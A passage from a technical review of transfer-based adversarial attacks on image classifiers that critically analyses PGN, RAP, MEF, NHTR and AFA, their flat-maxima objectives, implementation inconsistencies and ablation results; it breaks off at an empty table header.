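The finite difference keeps between 85% and 91% of the exact version's gain, depending on the target. It takes about a fifth as long as the exact version and uses no more memory than plain I-FGSM. The exact version is better on all four targets, but by at most 1.6 points, so there is little reason to use it.

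Ge and colleagues say the exact version's running time should in theory grow with the square of the image size. They attribute its much shorter actual running time to modest image sizes and a fast graphics card. There seems to be a simpler explanation. The exact run can't have stored the full Hessian, which would take about 274,000 MiB per picture, because the memory column lists only 7,887 MiB. It presumably computed the product Hĝ by differentiating twice, which takes a small multiple of the time needed for one gradient, however many pixels the picture has. This method uses extra memory because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first differentiation.

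Even the version that takes less computation needs two gradients per step. In training, where this doubling is a bigger problem, *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) penalises the gradients of only a few chosen layers. There is no obvious way to do the same in an attack, because the gradient with respect to the pixels has to pass back through every layer.

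Ge and colleagues also compared the perturbations, the changes that each version makes to the picture. The average cosine similarity between exact and approximate perturbations was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If every pixel value moved up or down by the same amount, a similarity of 0.90 would mean that 95% of the changes had the same sign in both versions. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between perturbations made with and without the penalty, which may also be high.

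A second check used shorter finite-difference steps, but it apparently weakened the penalty at the same time. On Inception-v4, the full PGN attack succeeded 91.6% of the time with the usual step of 1.6/255 (about 0.0063), 86.4% with a step of 0.0001 and 85.3% with 0.00001. Ge and colleagues conclude that shorter steps can't improve transfer, because the two gradients become so close that the attack loses its penalty. But the penalty's weight λ is δ times the step, and they apparently left δ at 0.5, so going from 0.0063 to 0.0001 would have made the penalty 63 times weaker. They would have needed a δ of about 31 to keep its strength. Because the penalty almost disappears in this check, the results don't show whether a more accurate estimate of the same penalty would improve transfer.

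The exact version may not even be the right standard. Inception-v3 and the ResNets use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network's raw scores are linear in the pixels, so the cross-entropy can curve upwards but never downwards. All the downward curvature is in the kinks where units switch, which exact differentiation ignores. The exact version therefore never detects downward curvature along the gradient, like that in the concave example, even near the top of a peak.

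A finite difference captures the effect of any kinks its step crosses. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025), which estimates curvature with finite differences, reports that adversarial examples near loss maxima consistently have a negative Hessian trace. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the pixel axes, so the surface there curves downwards on average. The exact and approximate penalties may therefore differ most around peaks, where the attacker most needs to know the curvature. In the comparison by Ge and colleagues, this did not visibly worsen the exact version's results, possibly because I-FGSM often stops at the edge of the budget rather than at a peak.

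### Two norms for one step

The PGN paper is inconsistent about how far downhill to compute the second gradient. Its theorem divides the gradient by its L2 norm before multiplying by α, as in the derivation above, but its printed algorithm divides by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

MI-FGSM also divides by the L1 norm, but a constant factor makes no difference there because scaling every gradient by the same positive number doesn't change the signs of the running total. In a finite difference, however, the divisor determines where the attack computes the second gradient. The table shows the result for α = 1.6/255 and a 299 × 299 colour picture, assuming for simplicity that all gradient entries have the same magnitude. It includes a third possible divisor, the mean absolute value.

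| Divisor | Change in each pixel value (0–255 scale) | L2 length of the step (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm, as in the theorem | 0.003 | 0.0063 |
| L1 norm, as in the algorithm | 0.000006 | 0.000012 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The L1 step is 518 times shorter than the L2 step here. The entries of real gradients vary in size, which makes the ratio smaller, but it would still be about 400 if the entries were normally distributed.

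A step that short would be partly lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. It changes each pixel value by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the 0–1 scale. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so every pixel value in the brighter half of the range would round back to its original value. The two gradients would then be almost the same, and the penalty would have almost no effect.

The results with shorter steps suggest that Ge and colleagues did not run the algorithm as printed. With the L1 norm, the step would already be negligible at α = 1.6/255, so reducing α further should hardly have changed the results. But the success rate on Inception-v4 fell by more than five points.

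Dividing by the mean absolute value would fit the choice of α better. Ge and colleagues reuse the attack's step size as the finite-difference step to avoid an extra setting. The attack moves every pixel value by 1.6/255, and the finite difference would move a typical pixel value that far only if the divisor were the mean. The mean is just the L1 norm divided by the number of pixel values, so it would be easy to write one for the other. With the mean, the second gradient would come from a picture about one full attack step further down. The difference between the gradients would then reflect the average curvature over that step, and may be a poor estimate of Hĝ at the starting point.

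The choice of divisor also changes λ, which is δ times the L2 length of the step. With δ = 0.5, λ would be about 0.003 with the L2 norm, 0.000006 with the L1 norm and 1.6 with the mean. Anyone reimplementing PGN should therefore take the divisor from Incv3_PGN_Attack.py, the attack script in the code Ge, Liu and colleagues released as *PGN*, rather than from the printed algorithm.

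## Averaging over a neighbourhood, and how much the penalty itself adds

PGN computes a blended gradient at each of twenty random points around the adversarial example, rather than at the example itself, and follows the average. Averaging over a neighbourhood steers an attack towards flat regions even without a penalty, though Ge and colleagues present it as a way to reduce noise. PGN's success rates are therefore weak evidence about the gradient penalty until the two effects are separated.

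### PGN's algorithm

The standard settings are a budget of ε = 16/255, ten steps, N = 20 samples per step, a neighbourhood radius of ζ = 3ε, a blending weight of δ = 0.5 and a momentum factor of 1. Each step goes like this:

1. Add random noise to the current picture. The noise changes each pixel value independently, by any amount between −48 and 48 on the 0–255 scale with equal probability.
2. Compute the input gradient g′ at the noisy picture.
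3. Move a short distance downhill from the noisy picture, against g′.
4. Compute the gradient g* at that point.
5. Blend the two as (1 − δ)g′ + δg*, which approximates the gradient of the penalised objective at the noisy picture.
6. Repeat the first five operations with fresh noise until there are twenty blended gradients, and average them.
7. Take an ordinary MI-FGSM step from the current picture, with this average in place of the gradient.

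With δ = 0.5 every gradient has the same weight, so the update is the average of forty gradients, half from random points and half from points slightly downhill of those. The attack computes 400 gradients per picture, compared with ten for MI-FGSM, and none of the 400 is computed at the picture it returns.

The noise is large, with a standard deviation of about 28 on the 0–255 scale, which a person would see as heavy grain. In a 299 × 299 colour picture, the noise has nearly the same total size every time, so every noisy picture lies about 56 from the adversarial example (in L2 distance, with pixel values scaled to 0–1). The adversarial example itself is at most 32.5 from the original picture. The downhill step is much smaller, about 0.006 or 3 depending on which divisor the code uses. The two gradients in a pair are therefore taken at nearly the same point, far from the points used for other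 pairs.

### From the largest gradient to an average

The original objective was the loss at the adversarial example minus λ times the largest gradient within ζ. Ge and colleagues replace both terms. Their working objective is

J(x′) − λ‖∇J(x′)‖, with x′ drawn at random within ζ of x,

and averaging over many draws turns this into the average loss in the neighbourhood minus λ times the average gradient size. They justify moving the loss term from x to x′ by saying that the two points are close when ζ is small, so raising the loss at one should raise it at the other. At 3ε they aren't close.

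Moving the loss term matters more than it seems to, because the average of the gradients in a neighbourhood is the gradient of the average loss there. An attack that follows the averaged gradient with λ = 0 is climbing a smoothed version of the loss surface, and smoothing lowers sharp peaks more than flat ones. If the surface is quadratic with Hessian H, and u is the noise,

average of J(x + u) = J(x) + (ζ²/6) · (sum of the curvatures along all pixel axes).

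The slope term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. At a peak the curvatures are negative, so the second term acts as a penalty on sharpness that grows with the square of the radius.

In the example with two peaks, the sharp peak has height 5 and curvature 100, and the flat peak has height 4 and curvature 10. Their averages over a radius of 0.3 are 3.50 and 3.85. The flat peak has the higher average at any radius above about 0.26, so averaging favours flat maxima even without the gradient penalty.

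The substitution loses sensitivity to the worst case. At a distance of 0.3 the loss has fallen to 0.50 on the sharp peak and 3.55 on the flat one, a difference of about 3, but the averages differ by only 0.35. Ge and colleagues chose the largest gradient because it reveals sharp regions that average gradients miss, yet their algorithm uses averages.

Qiu and colleagues describe a related weakness. They argue that plain random sampling can stop working as the attack proceeds, because most samples end up with similar losses and their penalty on the spread of losses then has nothing to penalise. They also prove that PGN is a special case of their attack, with a small radius and no search for bad points. The small-radius condition limits how far the proof applies to PGN as people run it, but the lack of a search is a real difference between the two attacks.

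### Results from Inception-v3

Ge and colleagues compared PGN with five other attacks, repeating each attack ten times with different random numbers. The table omits one of the five and gives average success rates in per cent for examples made on Inception-v3. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM are momentum attacks that also use gradients from nearby points. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with 20 random points within 1.5ε, and EMI-FGSM averages 11 points along the direction of the previous gradient. RAP raises the lowest loss found near the adversarial example.

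| Target | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM | RAP | PGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 49.0 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens3) | 22.6 | 41.6 | 33.0 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens4) | 22.0 | 41.6 | 31.9 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
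| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 10.9 | 25.0 | 17.0 | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Average of the six | 33.6 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 63.4 | 72.8 |

PGN does best on every target. It beats RAP by 4.7 to 10.2 points on the normally trained models and by 7.7 to 14.3 points on the adversarially trained ones. The standard deviations over ten runs are all below one point, so randomness in the attacks can't explain the ranking.

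PGN gains 39 points on average over MI-FGSM. But VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM gain 18 to 20 points over the same baseline without a gradient penalty, so at least some of the 39 points must be achievable with nearby gradients alone.

### Varying the samples, the radius and the blend

Transfer is lowest with one sample per step. It rises quickly up to about 12 samples, then levels off on normally trained models, with slight further gains. Ge and colleagues use 20 samples to balance transfer against computing time.

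The best radius depends on the target. Transfer to normally trained models peaks at ζ = 3ε, while transfer to adversarially trained models is still rising at that radius. Transfer falls on all targets only when ζ exceeds 4.5ε. These radii are far too large for a local measurement of curvature. Computing gradients on images with this much noise is close to data augmentation.

The sweep of δ is harder to interpret. With ζ fixed at 3ε, transfer rises with δ and peaks at δ = 0.5. A larger δ means a stronger penalty, so the peak could mark the best balance between high loss and small gradients. But δ = 0.5 is also where averaging two gradients with uncorrelated errors leaves the least noise. The sweep of N makes this second explanation less likely, because if noise were still a problem at 20 samples, adding more should help more than it does.

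### The penalty without sampling

The appendix of the PGN paper includes a test that comes close to isolating the penalty. Ge and colleagues took six existing attacks and replaced the gradient in each with the blended one, leaving out PGN's random sampling. Their printed averages include the surrogate, where nearly every attack succeeds almost 100% of the time, which makes the gains look smaller than they are. The averages over the six targets alone, in per cent, are:

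| Attack | Ordinary gradient | Blended gradient | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.4 | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.9 | 37.7 | 3.8 |
| NI-FGSM | 39.4 | 43.4 | 4.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 53.1 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
| EMI-FGSM | 52.2 | 54.7 | 2.5 |
| RAP | 63.6 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

(NI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient slightly ahead, in the direction of the momentum.)

The penalty helps every attack, but not by much. It adds 3.8 points to MI-FGSM, about a tenth of the 39 points that the full PGN attack gains.

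The gain from the penalty also varies widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Adding the penalty to MI-FGSM raises the success rate by 5.6, 7.0 and 6.1 points on the three normally trained models, but by only 1.4, 2.5 and 0.1 points on the three adversarially trained ones. On the hardest of these, the success rate goes from 11.7% to 11.8%, while the full PGN attack reaches 45.3%. The penalty alone therefore doesn't explain why PGN is effective against adversarially trained models.

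### Sampling without the penalty

The test with shorter finite-difference steps happens to be useful here, because at the shortest step the penalty all but disappears while the twenty samples remain. Success rates are in per cent:

| | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual step | 91.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Step of 0.00001 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 82.4 |

With very short steps, PGN becomes MI-FGSM with its gradient averaged over twenty random points. It can't become plain MI-FGSM, as Ge and colleagues say, because MI-FGSM succeeds only 51.0% of the time on Inception-v4. The averaged version keeps 34 of PGN's 41-point gain on Inception-v4 (84%) and 39 of its 45-point gain on Inception-ResNet-v2 (88%).

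On these three targets, adding the penalty to plain MI-FGSM raises transfer by about six points, and removing it from the full attack lowers transfer by about the same amount. The effects of the penalty and the sampling therefore seem roughly additive, at least on normally trained models. Some of the six points could come from having forty distinct gradients instead of twenty, but probably not many, because transfer hardly rises beyond twelve samples.

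### Two tables that disagree

Ge and colleagues report results for I-FGSM with the blended gradient twice, once in the comparison with exact second derivatives and once in the test without sampling:

| I-FGSM, without → with the penalty | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with exact derivatives | 27.8 → 37.9 | 19.1 → 28.6 | 38.1 → 45.7 |
| Test without sampling | 28.1 → 33.1 | 20.6 → 25.3 | 26.7 → 30.4 |

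The gains in the first row are about twice those in the second, probably because the first row's objective uses a random nearby point and the second's does not. If so, about half of the gain in the first row comes from computing gradients at that random point rather than from the penalty. The same doubt applies to the test that Ge and colleagues present as validating Assumption 1, because the penalised attacks in that test also used a random nearby point and the plain ones did not.

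The ResNet-101 results are also inconsistent between tables. Plain I-FGSM involves no randomness, so its success rate should be the same in both tables, but it is 38.1% in one and 26.7% in the other. PGN's success rate on ResNet-101 is also higher in the test with shorter steps (89.1%) than in the main results (81.2%). The two ablations may have used a different copy of ResNet-101, so the shares of 84% and 88% leave that model out.

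### Ablations by other teams

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, tested random sampling on its own, with momentum and no penalty. Their own attack, GGS, also averages gradients over twenty nearby points, but it places each point in the direction of the previous point's gradient. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and eight targets, of which three are adversarially trained and two are vision transformers. Their results also include the attack of *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (2023), or GRA, which uses gradients from the neighbourhood to correct the direction of each step and has no gradient penalty. The averages over the eight targets, without the surrogate, are:

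| Attack | Average success (%) | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 28.6 | no |
| Random sampling alone | 63.7 | no |
| GRA | 70.5 | no |
| PGN | 73.8 | yes |
| GGS | 79.9 | no |
| PGN with GGS's sampling | 81.2 | yes |

Random sampling alone accounts for 35 of PGN's 45-point gain over MI-FGSM. The other ten points are an upper estimate of what the penalty adds here, because PGN also computes twice as many gradients and may have sampled a wider neighbourhood. Niu and colleagues used a radius of 3ε for PGN and 2ε for their own attack, and they probably also used 2ε for random sampling alone. GRA, with a radius of 3.5ε and no penalty, comes within about three points of PGN.

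The last two rows give another estimate of the penalty's effect. When Niu and colleagues used their guided sampling inside PGN, the average was only 1.2 points higher than for GGS, despite twice as many gradients. The combination was better by 1.5 to 4.4 points on the six convolutional targets, but worse by 5.0 and 2.6 on the two transformers. The radius may have differed here too, so the penalty may not be the cause. Still, these results show little sign that the penalty adds much beyond what better sampling already provides.

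The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives the same picture with GNP in place of PGN. GNP penalises the gradient but doesn't sample, and GRA does the reverse. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten steps, the averages over twelve other models and defences are 33.1% for MI-FGSM, 38.9% for GNP and 65.4% for GRA. The gain is 6 points from the penalty and 32 from an attack built on neighbourhood gradients. (GRA computes many more gradients per step, and it adapts its step size as well as averaging.)

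Averaging over the neighbourhood accounts for between 78% and 90% of PGN's gain over MI-FGSM, depending on the test. The penalty accounts for most of the rest on normally trained convolutional models. It contributes little or nothing on adversarially trained models, although nobody seems to have tested the full attack without the penalty on those models.

### Why GNP reports larger gains

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the results Wu and colleagues report for GNP. At the same budget of 16/255, and with no sampling, their penalty adds about 17 points to I-FGSM and 16 to MI-FGSM. The corresponding gains from PGN's penalty are 3.0 and 3.8 points.

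Part of the gap comes from the choice of targets. Wu and colleagues averaged over ten undefended convolutional networks, while half the targets in the PGN test are adversarially trained. On the three normally trained targets alone, PGN's penalty adds 4.5 points to I-FGSM and 6.2 to MI-FGSM.

The choice of surrogate probably explains some more of the difference. Wu and colleagues used ResNet-50, while Ge and colleagues used Inception-v3. Niu and colleagues ran PGN from both, and on the seven targets common to both runs, its gain over MI-FGSM was 46 points from ResNet-50 and 25 from Inception-v3. If the penalty's contribution varied in the same proportion, the 6.2 points from Inception-v3 would become about 11 from ResNet-50. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which uses ResNet-50 and ten steps, GNP gained an average of 9.9 points over MI-FGSM on three undefended convolutional networks. This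 rough calculation suggests that GNP's penalty and PGN's do about equally well under similar conditions.

The difference between roughly 10 points and 16 still needs an explanation. Both GNP tests include Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2 as targets, and both use the same type of surrogate and the same budget. On these two targets, GNP's gains over MI-FGSM are 18.4 and 17.6 points in Wu and colleagues' results, but 8.4 and 10.4 in the benchmark. The surrogate's architecture and the choice of targets can't explain this gap.

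The most obvious remaining difference is that Wu and colleagues took a hundred steps instead of ten, which could plausibly help. GNP measures how the gradient changes within a distance of r = 0.01. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, each step covers a distance of about 2.4 (243 times r) when the attack takes ten steps, and 0.24 when it takes a hundred. With ten steps, the attack lands far outside the region where it measured the curvature, and the correction may no longer apply there. Taking a hundred smaller steps keeps it closer and lets it correct its course more often. However, the two tests also used different pictures and possibly different trained weights, and none of the teams varied only the number of steps for GNP.

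The strength of the penalty is a less likely explanation for the gap if PGN uses the L2 norm, as its theorem does. GNP's penalty weight λ is 0.008, and PGN's would then be about 0.003. Wu and colleagues tested different settings with I-FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and found that the gains changed little with r, or with β between 0.6 and 1.6. Making the penalty 2.5 times weaker therefore shouldn't remove most of its effect. But if PGN's code divides by the mean absolute gradient instead, its λ is about 1.6, and its second gradient comes from a point more than 300 times further away than GNP's. The two penalties would then measure the surface at such different scales that their gains need not match, even with the same surrogate, targets and number of steps.

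## Other ways to search for flat maxima

An attack can search for nearby points where the loss is low, or measure how sharply the loss surface curves, instead of penalising large gradients. Several teams have tried these alternatives, using updates that are much more similar than the reasons given for them. The later teams all report better transfer than PGN.

### RAP and the lowest loss nearby

RAP, the 2022 attack by Qin and colleagues, maximises the lowest loss in a box around the picture:

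maximise over x: min J(x + n), over all n that change no pixel value by more than εₙ.

The vector n is the "reverse" perturbation, because it works against the attack. Each step goes like this:

1. Start with n = 0 and change every entry of n by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Repeat, with a fresh gradient each time, until the total movement reaches εₙ.
3. Compute the gradient at x + n.
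4. Return to x and take an ordinary attack step with that gradient.

With the usual εₙ of 16/255, the search takes eight gradients and the attack step needs a ninth.

In the example with two peaks, RAP's objective, the lowest loss within a given radius, is higher on the flat peak for any radius above about 0.15. This is also the shift at which the flat peak becomes the better choice. A gradient penalty with λ equal to the radius switches to the flat peak too early, at 0.105, and plain averaging switches too late, at about 0.26.

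On real images, the search region is too large for this reasoning to hold. The usual εₙ equals the perturbation budget, so the region around every permitted image contains the clean image, as PGN's sampling neighbourhood does. A perfect search would therefore find a low loss around every permitted image, leaving RAP little basis for choosing between them. RAP presumably works because eight short steps don't find the true minimum.

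RAP also does worse than the plain attack in the early steps. Qin and colleagues suspect that searching for a robust region doesn't help while the picture still barely affects the surrogate, so their late-start version runs the plain attack for the first 100 of 400 steps. Niu and colleagues argue more generally that an attack has to preserve the maximum as well as the flatness.

Without the late start, RAP raised average success over twelve pairs of surrogate and target by 16.3 points for MI-FGSM and 9.3 points for I-FGSM. (The paper gives 9.6 for I-FGSM, but the rates in its table average 9.3.) The gains varied widely between pairs: RAP raised I-FGSM's success from 34.6% to 57.0% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, but lowered it from 53.7% to 53.0% with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. In a targeted test on Google's commercial image-recognition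 service, adding late-start RAP to a strong combination of techniques raised successes from 232 to 342 out of 500.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped invent RAP, adapt it to several surrogates in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They compute a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate and choose surrogates with different weaknesses. They call the new attack a correction of RAP, arguing that flatness controls only part of what determines transfer and that the difference between surrogate and target models also matters.

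### The gradient penalty lies between the plain attack and RAP

At each sampled point, PGN follows

(1 − δ)·g(x) + δ·g(x − αĝ),

where ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1. When δ = 0, this is the ordinary gradient. When δ = 1, only the second term remains, so the attack goes a distance α downhill, computes the gradient there and applies it at the starting point. RAP does the same thing if its search has a single inner step. The one difference is the shape of that step. RAP moves every pixel value by the same amount, while PGN moves each one in proportion to its gradient.

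The objectives match too. If the surface is nearly linear over a distance α, the lowest loss within that distance is J(x) − α‖g‖. A weighted average of the loss at x and the lowest loss nearby is then

(1 − δ)·J(x) + δ·(J(x) − α‖g‖) = J(x) − δα‖g‖,

which is the penalised objective with λ = δα. The gradient penalty is therefore a compromise between raising the loss at the picture and raising the lowest loss a short distance away. In the sweep by Ge and colleagues, transfer peaked at the even compromise, δ = 0.5, and was lower at the RAP end.

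This doesn't mean that PGN should beat RAP in general, because the two attacks search over very different distances. RAP's search can move up to 32.5 from the picture (in L2 distance, with pixel values scaled to 0–1), while PGN's downhill step is about 0.006 or 3.2 long, depending on which divisor the code uses. The surface is unlikely to be even roughly linear over 32.5, so RAP's results are a poor guide to how PGN would do at δ = 1.

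### Maximin Expected Flatness

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) sort the earlier attacks by two criteria. The first is whether the attack measures changes in the loss (zeroth order) or in its gradient (first order). The second is whether it uses the largest change within the neighbourhood (worst case) or the mean change (average case). They classify RAP as zeroth-order worst-case, and GNP and PGN as first-order worst-case. Attacks that only average the loss over random points are zeroth-order average-case.

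The classification fits the stated objectives better than it fits the algorithms. PGN never searches for the worst point, and GNP uses nearby gradients only to estimate its penalty. The first-order definition also differs from the penalties, because it measures how much the gradient changes nearby, while GNP and PGN penalise how large it is. On a steady slope the gradient is constant, so the slope counts as perfectly flat under the definition, but the penalty still applies in full.

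Qiu and colleagues conclude that worst-case attacks jump between sensitive spots, while average-case attacks have the opposite problem and settle too early on a mediocre plateau. They ran two attacks of each type for 100 steps on 100 images and measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps after success had levelled off. It was 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, the two worst-case attacks, and 0.38 and 0.88 for the average-case attacks. With only two attacks of each type, the test can't separate the effect of the type of flatness from the effects of other differences between the attacks. The gap between PGN and the nearer average-case attack is also smaller than the gap within either group.

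Their own attack, Maximin Expected Flatness or MEF, combines the two approaches:

maximise over x: min, over all centres c within γ of x, of the average loss within ξ of c.

MEF averages the loss over a small neighbourhood, which gives the smoothed loss from the discussion of sampling, so its objective is RAP's objective applied to the smoothed loss. It depends on the average loss in the worst nearby neighbourhood instead of the loss at the worst nearby point, so a single narrow dip has less influence.

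The derivation of this objective is weaker than the objective, because it assumes that the loss at every candidate centre is about the same as the loss at the picture. If that were true, there would be no point in searching for the worst neighbourhood.

At each step, MEF samples points around the image, shifts each one towards an expected lower loss, and computes the gradient there. It sets the direction of the shift using gradients stored at the previous step, so it needs only one new gradient per sampled point, whereas PGN needs two. Qiu and colleagues report that MEF beats PGN by 4 points with half the computation and by 8 points with equal computation.

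Reusing old gradients also seems to help transfer. In a test on 100 pictures, MEF, which reuses them, reached 90–98% success on Inception-v3 within ten steps, while versions with one to four proper search steps reached 84–90% even after a hundred. The lower success of the more thorough search fits the point about the clean picture, since a good enough search over a wide region ends up somewhere that no attack can improve. Qin and colleagues found that more inner steps helped RAP, but they shortened each step to match, so the search went no further.

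### Penalising curvature

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, an ICCV paper of 2025, introduces an attack called NHTR that targets curvature instead of steepness. Since the trace of the Hessian, tr H, is negative near a maximum, an attack that minimised it would look for sharper peaks. NHTR therefore reverses the sign and maximises the average of

J(x′) + λ·tr H(x′)

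over random points x′ near the picture.

Random sampling within a radius ζ already optimizes nearly the same objective, with λ = ζ²/6, so NHTR's contribution must come from what it adds to the sampling.

A standard method estimates the trace by averaging the curvature along many random directions v. The curvature along one direction comes from three losses:

[J(x + hv) + J(x − hv) − 2J(x)] / h².

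To save time, NHTR uses only the direction of the gradient, where earlier research found high curvature. The attack thus penalises the curvature in one direction per sample, although the paper describes it as suppressing curvature in all directions. With the paper's settings, the update at each sampled point is

0.3·g(x′) + 0.35·g(x′ + hv) + 0.35·g(x′ − hv).

PGN uses the starting point and the downhill point. NHTR adds an uphill point, which removes the gradient penalty. The downhill gradient differs from g(x′) by about −hHv and the uphill gradient by about +hHv, so the two corrections cancel when the gradients are averaged. In the two-pixel example with the loss x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂², the uphill and downhill gradients were (1, 1.2828) and (1, 0.7172). Their average is (1, 1), the ordinary gradient. NHTR changes the direction only where the curvature varies. In effect, it averages over the neighbourhood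 a little more, along the line of the gradient.

It still beats PGN in the paper's tests. The averages over five normally trained targets, in per cent, are:

| Surrogate | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 53.8 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 57.1 | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 69.3 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B | 58.3 | 62.9 | 67.8 |

NHTR computes three gradients per sample, one more than PGN. The printed NHTR algorithm divides the gradient by its L1 norm, as PGN's does, which would make the uphill and downhill steps too short to have any effect. If the code divides by the mean absolute gradient instead, the steps end about 6.5 from the sampled point, twice as far as PGN's. NHTR's gain could therefore come from averaging gradients over a wider region.

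The paper also measures the trace at the finished adversarial examples. With the sign reversed, it is 12.5 for RAP, 9.3 for PGN and 5.2 for NHTR, and the methods with smaller values transfer better. But if these are full traces with pixel values scaled to 0–1, a trace of −9.3 lowers the average loss at PGN's sampling radius of 48/255 by only about 0.05, and a trace of −5.2 lowers it by about 0.03. A difference of 0.02 in loss can't explain a gain of several points in success rate. Either the measurement uses another scale, or the curvature at the example itself explains little of why NHTR transfers better.

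### The Adversarial Flatness Attack

The Adversarial Flatness Attack, or AFA, comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. (They are a different team from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who named zeroth-order and first-order flatness in training.) AFA carries both definitions over to attacks. For all points x′ within ζ of x,

Ψ₀(x) = max [J(x) − J(x′)], the largest fall in loss nearby, and

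Ψ₁(x) = ζ · max ‖∇J(x′)‖, the largest gradient nearby times the radius.

AFA maximises

J(x) − λ_f · [β·Ψ₀(x) + (1 − β)·Ψ₁(x)], with β = 0.5.

The argument for combining them is that each has a weakness. Attacks such as RAP limit Ψ₀, and they can get stuck in a poor region if the radius or the search steps are too small. Attacks such as PGN limit Ψ₁, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these can settle in areas of what they call deceptive flatness, small flat patches surrounded by steep loss. The gradients near the picture are small, so the patch looks safe, but a slightly larger shift would lower the loss sharply. Loss differences over a wider area are supposed to guide the attack out of such patches.

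The combined measure can't do this as defined. The largest gradient already includes any steep part inside the radius, and neither measure detects a steep part outside it. Ψ₀ is also never larger than Ψ₁, an inequality that Zhang and colleagues themselves use. Any patch that looks flat by Ψ₁ therefore looks at least as flat by Ψ₀ at the same radius, so adding Ψ₀ can't expose it. Deceptive flatness may still be a problem for PGN in practice, because PGN samples random gradients and could miss the steep ones. The natural remedy would be a better search for large gradients. AFA contains such a search, though Zhang and colleagues emphasize the combination of the two measures more.

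### Four gradients and a change of sign

AFA keeps PGN's twenty random samples within 3ε, but computes four gradients for each:

1. g₀ at the sampled point x₀.
2. g₁ at x₁, a short step downhill from x₀.
3. g₂ at x₂, a short step from x₀ in the direction of −(g₁ − g₀).
4. g₃ at x₃, a short step downhill from x₂.

The third gradient is unusual. The difference g₁ − g₀ approximates the direction in which the gradient shrinks fastest, so a step in the opposite direction leads to a point with a larger gradient. This is one step of the search for the largest nearby gradient, which PGN's objective requires but its algorithm omits.

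The gradient of AFA's objective is then approximately

g₀ + λ_f · [β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂)].

When Zhang and colleagues plotted the average of this combination over the course of an attack, it turned negative after about the seventh of ten steps. They took this to mean that the attack had begun to move against the direction of increasing loss, so they added the three neighbouring gradients, g₁ + g₂ + g₃, to the combination. This change improved transfer from Inception-v3 to six target models.

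A negative entry in the gradient means that darkening that pixel raises the loss, so a negative average does not in itself indicate a problem. If most entries are negative, the attack darkens more pixels than it brightens, and the loss can still rise. Checking whether the attack is lowering the loss would require comparing the direction of the combination with that of g₀.

The stated settings make the diagnosis harder still to accept. Zhang and colleagues set λ_f = α × β. With α = 1.6/255 and β = 0.5, that is about 0.003, and their list of default settings gives 0.0032. Written out, the weights on the four gradients are:

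| | g₀ | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| After the repair | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.998 | 1.002 |

Before the repair, the attack is almost the same as MI-FGSM with random sampling. The flatness term could reverse the sign of the combination only if the expression in square brackets were about 320 times as large as g₀, but that expression consists of differences between gradients at neighbouring points. If the code follows the stated settings, the change of sign must come from g₀.

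After the repair, the zeroth-order flatness term, which was meant to cure deceptive flatness, changes each weight by less than 0.2%, so AFA follows almost a plain sum of four gradients. This sum contains a gradient penalty, which the repair introduced. Adding g₀ and g₁ with equal weights gives twice PGN's blended gradient at δ = 0.5, and adding g₂ and g₃ gives the same thing at x₂. To within 0.2%, AFA is therefore PGN with a second pair of gradients for each sample, taken where the slope is probably steeper.

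### What AFA gains, and from what

Adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 95.2% of the time with AFA and 90.5% with PGN. Across the six normally trained convolutional targets in that test, AFA averaged 91.9% and PGN 87.0%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AFA's lead over PGN fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AFA's components separately. One is their sampling method, which uses the gradients of the previous samples to shift each random point by up to 2.4/255 per pixel value. The table gives percentage success rates for attacks from Inception-v3, with PGN's results from the same paper's main tests for comparison.

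| Target | Sampling alone | PGN | AFA with uniform sampling | Full AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
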